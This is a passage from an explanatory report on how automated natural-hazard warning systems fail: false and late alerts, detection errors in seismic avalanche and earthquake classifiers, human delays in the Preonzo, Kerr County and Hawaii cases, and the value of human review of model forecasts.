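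*Autoencoder-based feature extraction for the automatic detection of snow avalanches* (Simeon, Pérez-Guillén and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of the three. Over two winters, five seismometers in a valley above Davos recorded 84 avalanches and 828 other events, including earthquakes, aeroplanes, helicopters and explosions at ski resorts. The researchers cut the recordings into ten-second windows and trained three random forests to distinguish avalanches from the other events. One used signal features chosen by experts, and the other two used features extracted by autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to compress a signal and rebuild it.

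The three classifiers found 67%, 71% and 70% of the avalanche signals. The paper describes the number of false alarms as relatively high. Its abstract gives no count, but it does report the macro-averaged F1, a combined score that falls when a classifier raises many false alarms. The dataset has about ten other signals for every avalanche, and at that ratio the scores imply that roughly 45% to 65% of the signals labelled as avalanches were something else. This is a rough calculation, and the share would probably be higher in everyday use, because the researchers looked for events mainly in periods when they knew avalanches were coming down. A system that runs all winter also has to handle weeks with aeroplanes and no avalanches.

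The right answers are also uncertain, because radar or cameras confirmed only 31 of the 84 avalanches. Three experts judged the signals by eye, and they agreed on the avalanche signals 58% of the time on average.

A later model may not be as much better as its 97% accuracy suggests. Simeon, van Herwijnen and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a deep learning-based seismic waveform classifier*, trained a neural network on 13 winters of recordings from Vallée de la Sionne, a test site in Valais, and tested it on events from two winters kept out of the training data. Accuracy is the share of all signals that a model labels correctly, so it depends on how many of them are avalanches. In the Davos dataset, a program that never reported an avalanche would have been 91% accurate.

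A classifier can detect most avalanches even when most of its alarms are false. Simeon and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Rubin and colleagues, whose classifier found 90% of avalanches with an accuracy of 93%, but only 13% of its alarms were real.

The newest publication, *Self-supervised learning for automated avalanche detection from seismic and infrasound data* (Simeon, van Herwijnen and colleagues, 2026), describes networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of a recording. The networks separated avalanche signals from other signals fairly well, with a silhouette score of up to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. There is no detection rate yet because a detector would still have to be trained on top of the networks.

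The 90% figure may still hold for larger avalanches at a well-instrumented test site. Cristina Pérez-Guillén, one of the developers, told Swissinfo that small avalanches barely stand out from the background noise and that the team is still working to reduce false alarms. Securing roads, railways and villages in real time is still a hope for the coming years.

Detection may also be too slow to close a road in time. Avalanche signals in the Davos recordings lasted between 13 and 113 seconds, and the Vallée de la Sionne model classifies snippets of 40 seconds. If the model has to wait for a full snippet, a short avalanche could be over before the result appears. This delay doesn't matter to a forecaster counting the avalanches that fell overnight, but it could mean that a barrier on the road directly below closes too late.

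### A few seconds before the shaking

Earthquake early warning works because data travel faster than seismic waves. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, detects an earthquake with the seismometers nearest to it and estimates its location, its magnitude and how strongly the ground will shake elsewhere. It passes the result to partners, who deliver alerts through the MyShake app, the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts, and the alert functions built into Apple and Android phones.

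On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Willits in northern California. The first message went out 5.5 seconds after the earthquake began, when the strong shaking had already spread 18 kilometres. ShakeAlert (2026) gives provisional figures for how this affected each town.

| Town | Distance from the epicentre | Warning before the strong shaking | Estimated shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
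| Willits | 12 km | About 0 seconds | Strong |
| Ukiah | 24 km | About 2 seconds | Moderate |
| Santa Rosa | 112 km | About 26 seconds | Light |
| Sacramento | 173 km | Not given | Weak |

The alert gave no warning to the people who needed it most and half a minute to people who hardly needed it. According to ShakeAlert, these times leave out the delay in reaching a phone, so the actual warnings were even shorter.

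Staff review ShakeAlert's alerts only after they have gone out, so they can withdraw a false alert but not prevent it. The software writes a summary of each larger detection, and staff check the summaries for earthquakes with an estimated magnitude of 4.0 or more before passing them on for publication. The Willits summary is time-stamped about five minutes after the earthquake struck.

### Five stations, no earthquake

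At 08:07 on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert issued an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. The alert went out through Wireless Emergency Alerts, MyShake and phone operating systems, and reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area.

Five seismometers had contributed to the message, according to ShakeAlert (2025). Their agreement was poor evidence of an earthquake. USGS's preliminary account, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), reports that three of the stations produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres malfunctioned. A fourth seismometer was faulty. The fifth stood in a town and had picked up local noise. Such noise is common but rarely strong enough to matter.

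The five votes therefore came from only three separate faults. If each fault had a 1% chance of occurring on a given day, five independent faults would coincide at a given set of stations on one day in ten billion. Three would coincide ten thousand times as often, on one day in a million, and a network with hundreds of stations has many possible sets where this could happen. Voting protects against independent sensor errors, but it gives little protection when several sensors share a cable, logger, power supply or piece of software.

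The software had safeguards against such signals, but USGS says they "proved insufficient in this case". It is changing how the software recognises false triggers, while keeping the requirement for extremely fast detection. One possible change would be to count all stations on the same communications link as one vote. Another would be to wait for more stations, at the cost of seconds that people near a real earthquake don't have. (An earlier explanation, which SFist relayed from the head of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, blamed a faulty power system at one station. The USGS account is later and more specific.)

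Adding sensors does not eliminate false alarms either. Smartphones can serve as crude seismometers, and there are a lot of them. *A statistical approach for controlling the probability of false alarm* (2022) describes two detections by a smartphone network. A real earthquake near Genoa triggered 21 phones, while 108 phones near Acapulco triggered without an earthquake. The study proposes examining the pattern of the triggers as well as their number. An earthquake wave spreads out from one point at a known range of speeds, so the phones should trigger in a matching order. The Acapulco triggers failed this test at both wave speeds the researchers tried, so the researchers classified the detection as false.

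Machine learning can help filter individual signals. In *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning* (2019), deep neural networks distinguished earthquakes from nuisance signals with 99.5% accuracy, and the researchers hoped that warning systems might avoid almost all false and missed detections. But that accuracy still means five mistakes in every 1,000 signals, and seismometers record nuisance signals all the time. A filter trained on lorries and slammed doors may also be of little use on data garbled by a broken link, unless its training included similar faults.

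### An earthquake of the wrong size

At 08:26 on 24 August 2026, an earthquake of magnitude 4.7 struck Yibin in Sichuan. Five seconds later, a widely followed warning network run by the Institute of Care-Life in Chengdu estimated its magnitude at 7.7.

Reuters' *Chinese research institute apologises after sparking alarm with 7.7 quake alert* (2026) lists corrections to 6.4 at the sixth second, 3.7 at the seventh, 4.1 at the eighth and 3.9 at the sixteenth. Each whole step in magnitude means about ten times as much ground motion on a seismometer, so the first estimate of 7.7 corresponds to thousands of times as much motion as 3.9.

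The institute apologised and promised to investigate. It also said, according to the Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), that some error is inevitable because the network produces its estimates automatically before the earthquake has ended. Every such system has to estimate how an earthquake will continue from its first few seconds, and the estimate can be too high or too low. The final estimate in this case was 0.8 below the official magnitude, and an underestimate of that size in a large earthquake could leave people without an alert.

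The network corrected its worst error within two seconds, far faster than any human reviewer could have, but some users' phones had already sounded. A rule that held back an alert until two successive estimates roughly agreed would probably have stopped this one, but it would also have widened the zone around the epicentre that gets no warning.

Waiting doesn't always improve the estimate, though. At Willits the first magnitude estimate, 5.7, was almost exactly right. It then rose to 6.1 at 16.9 seconds before settling at 5.8. The higher estimate widened the area where the system predicted people would feel shaking. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Christie Rowe of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory attributes the alerts in Reno, more than 180 miles away, to an initial estimate that was too high. Based on ShakeAlert's figures, the overestimate appears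 to have come later, when the estimate reached 6.1.

### The wrong people, or the wrong hour

More than a million people received an alert for the Willits earthquake, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*. Many of them felt nothing, partly because of the overestimate and partly because the alert threshold was low. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports that people in Oakland, Berkeley and Concord got the alert because the minimum for delivery was "weak" shaking, which people often don't notice.

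Each delivery channel has its own rule. Wireless Emergency Alerts go only to areas where ShakeAlert expects at least light shaking, and only if the estimated magnitude reaches 5.0. MyShake uses the same data with a lower threshold, which is probably why it alerted people in San Jose and Modesto. One neighbour can therefore get an alert when another doesn't, depending on which app they installed. Reno is outside ShakeAlert's service area, but mobile phone alerts can reach across the state line.

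Whether these were false alarms depends on who is judging. The earthquake was real, its location was right to within about half a kilometre, and the system worked as designed. To someone in Oakland who dived under a desk and felt nothing, the alert may have seemed no different from the Carson City one. A letter to USGS after the Carson City alert, published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), had already included questions about both the false detection and the criteria for sending alerts. Better sensors could prevent another false detection, but only a decision about the threshold will change how many people receive an alert for shaking they can't feel.

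A threshold can also keep a false detection from triggering phone alerts. In March 2026 the USGS's automatic detection system reported several earthquakes in northern and central California that had not happened, with magnitudes between 3.2 and 3.8. Those magnitudes are far below the threshold for Wireless Emergency Alerts, and SFist reports that no phones sounded this time.

Some failures occur in delivery rather than detection. In October 2023, a California test alert scheduled for 10:19 a.m. woke people around the Bay Area at 3:19 a.m. USGS blamed a time zone mix-up, and the seven-hour gap matches the difference between California's summer time and Coordinated Universal Time, which computers commonly use. No seismometer, voting rule or earthquake model could have caught the error. Catching it required checking the delivery settings, and a person had plenty of time to do that because the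 test was planned in advance.

### When the system is silent

A dead sensor is usually harder to notice than a false alarm, because it sends no alert, just like a working sensor on a slope where nothing is moving.

This is why the time needed to notice a fault matters as much as how often faults occur. Sättele and colleagues calculate a component's availability roughly as follows:

availability = 1 − failure rate × average time to detect and repair a failure

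A component that fails once every two years is available 99.95% of the time if the operators find and repair the fault within nine hours. If nobody notices the fault for a month, availability falls to about 96%. An automatic self-test that reports faults immediately can therefore do more for reliability than a sensor that breaks half as often.

The hazard itself can also destroy the sensors. At Preonzo, where experts were watching an unstable rock face, five instruments measured widening cracks and a surveying device tracked 14 reflectors on the rock. As the collapse approached in May 2012, more and more of them failed. Sättele and colleagues estimate that a sensor had a 40% chance of having failed by the day before the collapse, and that most were gone shortly before the rock fell. The failures weren't independent, because the same moving rock was breaking all the sensors.

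The Preonzo system dealt with this by having many more sensors than it needed and a diagnostic program that reported failures at once. The designers also made it fail-safe, which means a technical fault leads to the safer outcome, in this case a message to the experts. Sättele and colleagues estimated a 98.8% chance that the automated part would deliver its warning.

Fail-safe design, which treats a fault as danger, becomes less practical as an automatic alert reaches more people. It is easy when the alert goes only to experts, because a fault only means a phone call for them. On a road with automatic lights, it would mean turning the lights red whenever a sensor stops reporting. This would keep drivers safe, but every flat battery would close the road, and drivers would see it as another false alarm. The approach hardly works for earthquake warning, since nobody would want a million phones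 to receive an alert each time a data link fails.

Redundancy also has to extend beyond the sensors. At the Illgraben, one data logger controls all four lower sensors. If it fails, the system loses the vote between geophones and radars, and only the upper geophone remains as a backup, because it has its own logger.

### Conditions outside the system's experience

A threshold or a trained model depends on the past events available to its designers. The Illgraben analysis used 44 events, and the Davos classifiers were trained on 84 avalanches from two winters at a single site. When a new event is unlike those, a threshold is still either crossed or not, and a two-category classifier still assigns one of its categories. Neither flags the event as unusual unless someone has designed it to.

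Failures of this sort are hard to document because the extreme cases that would reveal them are rare. This is true of the Swiss danger-level model at the highest levels, and of an alarm on a slope where an avalanche larger than any in living memory could still happen. Such an avalanche might be easier to detect than a small one because it shakes the ground harder, but it might also take a new path that misses the sensors.

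A classifier may also fail in a new location, because the ground and the background noise differ from valley to valley, and a railway or ski resort adds signals of its own. A planned test of the Vallée de la Sionne classifier will check whether it works at the same site with data from a different type of sensor, a fibre-optic cable. A commune that wanted to install the classifier in another valley would need to test it there first, probably for several winters, with people or radar checking what came down.

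### Do false alarms make people stop responding?

Most designers assume that they do, and there is laboratory evidence for it. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants in total, who did a simulated quality-control job alongside other tasks. An alarm helped them spot faults. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

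In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most participants ignored a significant number of them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

Ignoring a doubtful alarm can be sensible. If p is the chance that an alarm is true, B is the benefit of responding to a true alarm and C is the cost of responding to a false one, it pays to respond whenever

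p × B > (1 − p) × C

For somebody standing in a stream bed below a possible debris flow, responding to a true alarm could save their life (B) and takes only a short walk (C). If B is 1,000 times as large as C, responding is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 500 is true. By the same reasoning, a person who can't check whether an alarm is true should respond either to every alarm or to none, depending on whether enough of them are true to make responding worthwhile.

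Many people do neither. In earlier experiments by Bliss and colleagues, which Manzey and colleagues review, most participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. If a quarter were true, they tended to respond to about a quarter of all alarms. In the invented example from the start, 28% of the warnings were true. If residents behaved in this way and responded to only 28% of all warnings, a system with 95% detection would remove about 27% of the risk, instead of the 90% it removes when nearly everyone responds.

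Other results make the cry-wolf effect look weaker. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly still responded quickly when only 39% of the alarms were true, but clearly slowed down at 25%. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, letting participants check each alarm against the underlying data greatly reduced the effect. It mattered how busy participants were with other tasks, but the effort each check took made little difference.

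The experiments tested people at computers, with no homes at risk. In the first, the participants were students who could earn up to 8 euros extra for good performance. Fear might keep real residents responding to alerts for longer than the participants did, or a needless night in a sports hall might put them off sooner. Rowe told Palma that she would rather receive an alert and feel no shaking than miss one that mattered. She is a seismologist, so her tolerance may not be typical, but her view fits the calculation above, in which a needless earthquake alert inconveniences most people very little.

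An alarm is more disruptive when it closes the only road to a village, and being able to check it matters more. A local official with a camera on the slope can see whether an avalanche came down, although snowfall or darkness may hide it. A driver at a red light below the Illgraben can't see the upper catchment, and a person with four seconds' warning of an earthquake has no time to check. For them, the nearest substitute is an explanation afterwards. The laboratory experiments didn't test whether a prompt and honest explanation preserves trust as well as a check beforehand.

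Sättele and colleagues left false alarms out of their reliability model for the automated part of Preonzo, reasoning that its alerts go to experts, who should remain willing to respond even if messages are frequent. The second experiment supports this, since experts can check the data. The fourth experiment is a reason for caution, because extra work changed how people responded, and experts are likely to be busiest during the storm or rock movement that sets off the alarms.

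A driver can't ignore a physical barrier as easily as a red light. But with a barrier, every false alarm closes the road until somebody establishes that the slope is safe and reopens it.

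## How do warnings fail when a person has to decide?

A person who must approve an alarm before it sounds can stop a false one, but may also delay or miss a real one because they are asleep, unsure, or waiting for someone else to act. These failures are harder to study than a broken geophone because they rarely leave a record. The best measured case is a Swiss rockslide in which the warning worked only on the second attempt.

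### The Preonzo rockslide

In 1989, residents of Preonzo in Ticino noticed a new crack in the mountain above them. The unstable rock threatened a road and an industrial area where 60 to 70 people worked. By 2012, a warning system alerted the canton's geologists whenever the rock moved faster than a few millimetres a day, a threshold set by the system's designers. The alerts served little purpose that spring, because from early April the faster-moving sensors stayed above the lowest threshold and the geologists checked the data more often whether or not an alert came in.

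At the start of May they informed the local authorities, who formed a crisis team with the geologists and safety officers. Several days of heavy rain then made the rock move faster. Sättele and colleagues report that on 6 May most sensors pointed to a collapse the next day. The team evacuated the factories on 7 May, though one published account dates the order to 6 May. The rain stopped, the rock slowed, and a day later the team let people back in to spare the factories further losses. On 12 May the rock accelerated again, and the team ordered a second evacuation.

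By 14 May the rock was moving at up to four centimetres an hour. Lorenz Meier, a physicist helping to monitor it, told Sturzenegger (2012, *Es wäre einer der grössten Felsstürze seit Jahrzehnten*) that evening that much pointed to a collapse that night or the next day. But he said the forecast was very uncertain and a bit like reading coffee grounds. The rock came down early the next morning and hurt nobody. Loew, Gschwind and colleagues (2017) put the volume at 210,000 cubic metres, and Sättele and colleagues at about 300,000. Three hours after the collapse, the fresh debris started moving again and reached the foot of the slope, but it destroyed no infrastructure.

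The geologists used the inverse velocity method to estimate the date of the collapse. They plotted 1 divided by the rock's speed against time. As a slope accelerates towards failure, this value often falls in a roughly straight line, and the forecast date is the day the line reaches zero. Suppose a crack widens by 1 centimetre a day now and by 2 centimetres a day in five days' time. The inverse velocity falls from 1 to 0.5, so the line reaches zero after another five days.

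Real slopes move less regularly. Petley (2016), in *Forecasting the time of failure*, points out that rain caused bumps in the Preonzo movement record and that the data were very noisy even in the last days. A line fitted to readings up to the end of 2011 did predict a collapse in 2012, which helps with planning but not with deciding whether the morning shift should go to work. Researchers later recalculated the forecasts day by day and found that, on several days in April too, data from the fastest-moving sensors predicted a collapse the next day. A program that evacuated the factories whenever those forecasts agreed would have done so several times before the crisis team made its one mistake.

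### A detection probability of 0.85

Sättele and colleagues then asked how a bolder or more cautious team would have changed the outcome. They simulated the weeks before the collapse 10,000 times, randomly varying which sensors broke and what the others forecast. They replaced the team with two simple rules, each of which ordered an evacuation if too few sensors still worked or if a large enough share of the working sensors forecast a collapse for the next day.

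| | Less risk-tolerant rule | More risk-tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate if the number of working sensors is below | 6 | 3 |
| Or if this share of sensors forecasts a collapse for the next day | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that an evacuation was in place on 15 May | Close to 1 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| Lowest expected cost of evacuations | 400,000 francs | 215,000 francs |

The automated part had a 98.8% chance of delivering its warning, and nearly all of the 1.2% chance of failure came from the mobile phone network, which had no backup.

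The 99% reliability figure for the machine and the 85% figure for the decision-maker describe different tasks. The machine had to pass on a message that the rock was moving, while the decision-maker had to work out on which day it would fall. The decision-maker was also simulated, with no human taking part. A siren programmed to sound when half the sensors agreed would have missed as many collapses as the risk-tolerant simulated decision-maker did. The 85% is better understood as the result of waiting for strong agreement among unreliable forecasts, whether a person or a machine does the waiting.

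Waiting didn't prevent false alarms either. The risk-tolerant rule had more than a one-in-three chance of triggering an unnecessary evacuation eight or nine days before the collapse, around when the real team ordered one. More sensors helped only partly. With 30 instead of 10, the chance that the forecasts would trigger an evacuation under this rule on the day of the collapse rose from 0.59 to 0.76. The real crisis team acted more like the cautious rule.

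These numbers come from a single slope, and the researchers fitted the simulated forecasts to a collapse that had already happened. They treated the sensors as interchangeable, although those on the slower part of the slope gave later dates. They also left out the rain data that the real team used, so they expected their simplified rules to underestimate what the system could do. The costs are probably too low, because the simulation assumed that an evacuation based on the forecasts lasts two days. According to a caption to Sturzenegger's interview, the factories resumed work on 21 May, nine days after the second order. The figures can't serve as a general error rate for human decisions, but they show how much the outcome can depend on attitude when everyone has the same data.

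### What avalanche experts say about their own decisions

No comparable simulation exists for avalanches. For *Towards the Evaluation of Human Factors in Avalanche Early Warning Systems*, Sättele, Bründl and Zwirglmaier interviewed five Swiss experts for about two hours each. The experts had been assessing avalanche danger for 13 to 25 years.

All five experts rated weather forecasts and data from automatic stations as very important for judging an extreme situation. Four said the same of weather radar and three of local observers' measurements. All five rated the national avalanche bulletin as important, but not very important, and used it for the general picture. A better automated danger level would therefore improve a source that these experts already treat as background. For the local decision, they look at fresh snow, drifting snow, the stability of the snowpack, the slope directions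 at risk and recent avalanches. Then they assess whether an avalanche would be large enough to reach a road or a building.

The experts' own observations ranked surprisingly low. They explained that in extreme situations they often can't get out to make any. Field information is one of the main advantages Swiss forecasters have over the models, but they lose much of it in a severe storm, just when a commune has to decide about its road.

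Missing observations also explain the two errors they described. In one, experts misjudged the state of the barriers that hold snow on a slope, and missed the avalanche when the barriers failed under a heavy load. In the other, they fired explosives to trigger a controlled avalanche and assumed that it had worked, although nobody could go and check. According to Sättele and colleagues, skipping a step in the assessment is seldom critical in this work, but experts often misinterpret incomplete data. At Preonzo, fewer working sensors counted as a reason to evacuate, whereas in both avalanche cases the experts responded to missing information by making the more reassuring assumption.

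The experts said their performance depends on experience, familiarity with the area, daily contact with avalanches, intuition, self-confidence, physical condition and tolerance of stress. They considered organisational factors just as important, including reliable data, a second person to share the decision, clear authority to decide, documented procedures, working hours and the way managers treat mistakes. A survey of 392 avalanche professionals by Johnson and colleagues, which the interview study cites, likewise linked good decisions to training, clear procedures and a strong safety culture, and poor ones to operational pressure and weak management.

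Five interviews can't show how much any of these factors matters. The experts knew each other's work well, had similar training, and worked partly from answers that the researchers had printed on sticky notes beforehand. People may also overrate the value of their own experience. The researchers built a model that turns such factors into probabilities, but the numbers they put into it were best guesses.

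Errors are also harder to define in avalanche warning than in a nuclear power plant, where an operator who departs from the written procedure has made an error by definition. An avalanche expert's critical snow depths are only indications, and the expert is supposed to adapt them to the situation. A closure may have been right even if no avalanche follows.

### Nobody on watch in Kerr County

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, and killed more than 100 people there, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) examines the federal side of the warning, and Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026) reports its findings. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes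 a separate investigation by the state legislature, and KSAT (2025) compiled a timeline from records and testimony. The sequence of events below draws on all four sources.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning for the area around Hunt |
| 2:52 | A 911 caller upstream reports that the river is rising high and fast |
| 3:38 to 4:42 | Federal forecasters call the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office, without success |
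| 4:03 | The forecasters raise the warning to a flash flood emergency, their most urgent alert |
| 4:35 | The river peaks at Hunt, at 29 feet |
| 5:01 or 5:34 | The county sends its own alert through a system called CodeRED |
| About 5:30 | The county judge and the emergency coordinator wake up |

The sheriff told lawmakers that the CodeRED alert went out at 5:01, but KSAT found no record of one before 5:34. By either time, the river had already peaked at Hunt.

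The forecasters were at work that night, and their first warning gave the Hunt area an estimated 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage. But the county had no one in place to turn the warning into local action, such as sending people to wake campers or clear low ground. The county judge, who in Texas heads the county government, was at a lake house near Austin, and the sheriff was asleep. The emergency coordinator had felt ill since 2 July, and the legislative investigation described him as "sick and asleep in bed with no delegate at the watch".

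Under the county's plan for absences, the most senior commissioner was to stand in for the judge, and the judge was to name a substitute for the coordinator. But the coordinator would get a substitute only if the judge knew about the illness and acted on it. The coordinator had taken 3 July off, so the county had at least a day to arrange cover. Investigators found no evidence that anyone from the county joined a state call that day about possible storms over the holiday weekend.

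This failure is easier to prevent than a wrong forecast. The Swiss radar alarm systems described earlier resend a message through another channel when nobody confirms it. A county could similarly keep a night roster and, if one person doesn't answer, call the next within minutes. Nobody can say how many lives this would have saved, because an official who woke at 1:14 would still have had to believe the warning and reach people along the river in the dark.

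The federal warning gave Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, an effective lead time of only 26 minutes, against a goal of 65. The inspector general criticised the Weather Service's practice of averaging lead times across a region. Averaging can hide a shortfall like Kerrville's, since the average of 106 and 26 minutes is 66, which would have met the goal.

### The fear of being wrong again

The 1:14 warning was the ninth flash flood warning for that stretch of the Guadalupe since 2020, according to Kerr County Lead (2026), and none of the earlier eight was followed by mass casualties. The sheriff testified that he had gone to bed without worrying about the weather, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). It is unknown whether the earlier warnings influenced him. Officials who hold back for fear of a false alarm seldom write the reason down, so this kind of failure is hard to prove from documents.

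Preonzo comes closer to a documented example. The crisis team ended the first evacuation after a day because the rock had slowed and the closed factories were losing an estimated 100,000 francs a day. The decision was reasonable given what the team knew, but it meant that people were back at work under the slope for several days in the week before it fell. The team's best decision may have been to order a second evacuation on 12 May, less than a week after the first had proved unnecessary.

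At Vajont in northern Italy, experts had watched a mountainside above a reservoir speed up and slow down twice, and in 1963 they expected it to slow down again. Instead, 270 million cubic metres of rock slid into the water within 45 seconds, and the wave killed almost 2,000 people in the villages below, which had not been evacuated. The cause was a wrong forecast rather than a fear of embarrassment, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Each time a slope calms down, the next warning seems less credible, which gives an official who doesn't want to close the road a respectable reason to wait.

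The pressure can also favour warning. Forecasters can be slow to lower a danger level, as they may have been in February 2021, whereas an official who closes a road hears complaints from hotels and employers the same afternoon. This suggests that forecasters will tend to warn too much and local authorities to act too little, even when they agree about the snow. A reviewer added to the process will have the same incentives as the office that employs them.

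### Whose decision is it?

Kerr County's emergency plan told the county judge and the mayor to offer general guidance and put either the emergency coordinator or the city manager in charge of the overall response, according to The Texas Tribune's *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (2025). City officials had to take the lead at first because the three top county officials were missing. When a plan assigns a job to one office "or" another, each can assume that the other has started, and at four in the morning it may take them a while to find out whether that is true.

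Information was divided as well as authority. The forecasters knew how much rain was falling and wanted someone in the county to tell them what the river was doing. The 911 caller had described that 46 minutes before the forecasters' first recorded attempt to reach the coordinator or the sheriff's office.

The Weather Service office had also lost the meteorologist who maintained contact with local partners. Its staff told the inspector general that this and five other vacancies had not affected their response. They were judging their own performance, but they may be right, since a liaison officer can't reach a coordinator by phone while the coordinator is asleep. Staff did say that those contacts could weaken over time without a full-time person in the post.

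Preonzo had a simpler arrangement. The geologists who read the sensors sat on the same crisis team as the local authorities, and an intervention plan written in advance put the police in charge of clearing the factories and closing the road. Such a team is easier to assemble for one slope that has been moving for 20 years than for a whole county on a holiday night.

Training is a partial remedy at best. Texas's emergency management chief, Nim Kidd, told legislators that coordinators need only a mayor's or judge's signature to get the job, and that this must change. Bills on the matter failed in 2025. Yet the Kerr County coordinator had completed several state and federal courses before the flood. In Valencia in October 2024, a late flood alert led to a dispute over which authority should have sent it.

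### A person sends the wrong alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false alert saying that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An employee of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had sent it during an unannounced exercise at a shift change. The US Federal Communications Commission investigated and found that the recorded exercise message began and ended with the word "exercise" but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill". The employee said he had believed the attack was real.

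A human was in the loop in the strict sense, and the employee even confirmed his choice when the software prompted him. But the confirmation added almost no independent evidence, because it came from the same person with the same mistaken belief. The seismometers in Nevada that shared a faulty data link had the same flaw. Colleagues who had heard the recording understood that it was an exercise, and any of them could probably have stopped the alert if the procedure had required a second person to confirm it.

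The correction reached phones 38 minutes after the false missile alert. The agency had prepared a message for an attack but none for withdrawing an alert, and its staff spent part of the delay working out whether they were allowed to send a correction. The Sichuan earthquake network, by contrast, revised its worst estimate within two seconds, because new data kept arriving and the program recalculated without needing approval. A person who has made a mistake may not keep receiving data that reveals it, and may also need permission to acknowledge it.

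Hawaii's agency afterwards required two people to send an alert. A second approver makes sense for a rare, dramatic alert that a tired employee might send by mistake. The rule would not have helped in Kerr County, because during a flash flood at night it means reaching a second official, who may be asleep and not answer the phone.

### Blatten: a village emptied in time

On 28 May 2025 the Birch Glacier collapsed and buried most of Blatten, a village in the Lötschental in Valais, under ice and rock. The roughly 300 residents had left by 19 May, but one man died.

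Rock had broken off the peak above the glacier and piled up on the ice, and its weight pushed the glacier downhill. Specialists tracked the movement with cameras and radar, and shortly before the collapse the glacier was advancing around ten metres a day. The canton's natural hazard specialists assessed the danger, and the local authorities ordered the evacuation.

The measurements showed that the mountain was moving, but not how it would fail. At first the main concern was a large rockslide from the peak. Much of the peak then came down in smaller pieces, and the glacier underneath became the greater threat. An automatic rule for the rock face alone might have counted those smaller falls as a reduction in danger. People had to work out what the debris would do to the ice and how far a collapse would travel, and then keep a village empty for more than a week while its houses were still standing.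 No threshold from past events at the site covered this kind of collapse.

Lead time also contributed much to the outcome. The specialists had days to look, disagree and change their minds, which they would never have with a dry-snow avalanche or an earthquake. Blatten is therefore good evidence for human judgement when a hazard builds up slowly under continuous observation, but weak evidence for the judgement of a reviewer who has five minutes.

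Two years earlier, authorities in eastern Switzerland had evacuated Brienz before about 1.2 million cubic metres of rock came down and stopped a few metres short of the village. A landslide expert who had taken part in similar decisions wrote in The Conversation that those responsible would have had many sleepless nights. Both evacuations are now remembered as successes because the slopes did collapse. If either slope had stabilised, the same decision on the same data would have resembled the 7 May evacuation at Preonzo, but with a whole village displaced.

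## What is a human reviewer meant to add, and does review deliver it?

A reviewer usually starts from a model's finished answer and has much less time than the specialists at Blatten had. Under those conditions, even people with something useful to add may fail to add it. Successes like Blatten are a common argument for having a person approve every warning, but they may not carry over to this kind of review.

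### Information the model doesn't have

Forecasters have some information that the model doesn't receive, such as news of the day's avalanches. The Swiss danger-level model uses 24-hour averages of temperature and solar radiation, which Pérez-Guillén and colleagues point out don't capture rapid changes, such as a sharp rise in temperature around midday. A forecaster can see that rise in the weather forecast.

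This argument is sound, but reviewers could lose some of their advantage if future models use field reports too. Reviewers also often don't receive those reports in a severe storm.

### Conditions that weren't in the training data

People can reason about a situation they have never seen, but a model depends on past cases, and extreme ones are rare. On the days the Swiss model ran in the winter of 2020–2021, 0.2% of the dry-snow danger levels in the bulletin were level 5, the highest.

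Forecasters have little experience of extreme storms either. Someone with 20 years in the job has seen about as many as a model's training data would contain from 20 winters. Forecasters can also draw on physics, events in other countries and accounts of disasters from before the weather stations existed, but it is unclear how much this helps on the day of a storm.

An experiment with US weather forecasters gives some reason to doubt the argument. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters who had a machine-learning model with forecasters who didn't. On the storms where forecasters with the model did badly, those without it did badly too. Those storms were difficult but not unprecedented, so the result is only indirect evidence. The argument is still a reason to keep experts available, but the evidence for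 it comes from single cases like Blatten.

### Weighing one harm against another

A forecast alone can't determine whether to close a road. Suppose an avalanche has a 2% chance of reaching the road tonight, and the road is the only way to the hospital. Closing it could harm a patient, but leaving it open could kill a driver. More snow data would improve the 2% estimate but wouldn't show which risk to take. Likewise, the two rules in the Preonzo simulation used the same information about the rock but set different levels of acceptable risk.

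This is the strongest of the arguments, but it doesn't require a person to review each alert. A commune could set its closure threshold in October, after talking to the hospital and the hotels. Deciding case by case lets an official take account of an ambulance already on its way, but it also exposes the official to the pressures of the day, such as the cost of the idle factories at Preonzo.

### Public trust

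People may accept a closure more readily if a forecaster they know of supports it. Techel told Hartl that models might do much of the forecasting in ten years, and that this might make it even more important for people to explain the danger to users. That is a good reason to have a forecaster write or present the bulletin, but they can explain a danger level without having approved it.

Public trust alone is a weak argument for human review, because trust based on a check is justified only if the check works. A reviewer who approves almost everything may reassure the public without improving the warnings. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, has made this criticism of human oversight policies in general.

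### Catching the model's errors

A reviewer can also catch faults, such as a broken sensor, an impossible wind reading or a snow layer that makes no sense. Techel told Hartl that he never looks at the instability model's output alone. He also checks the snowpack simulation to see whether the layers at some stations look plausible.

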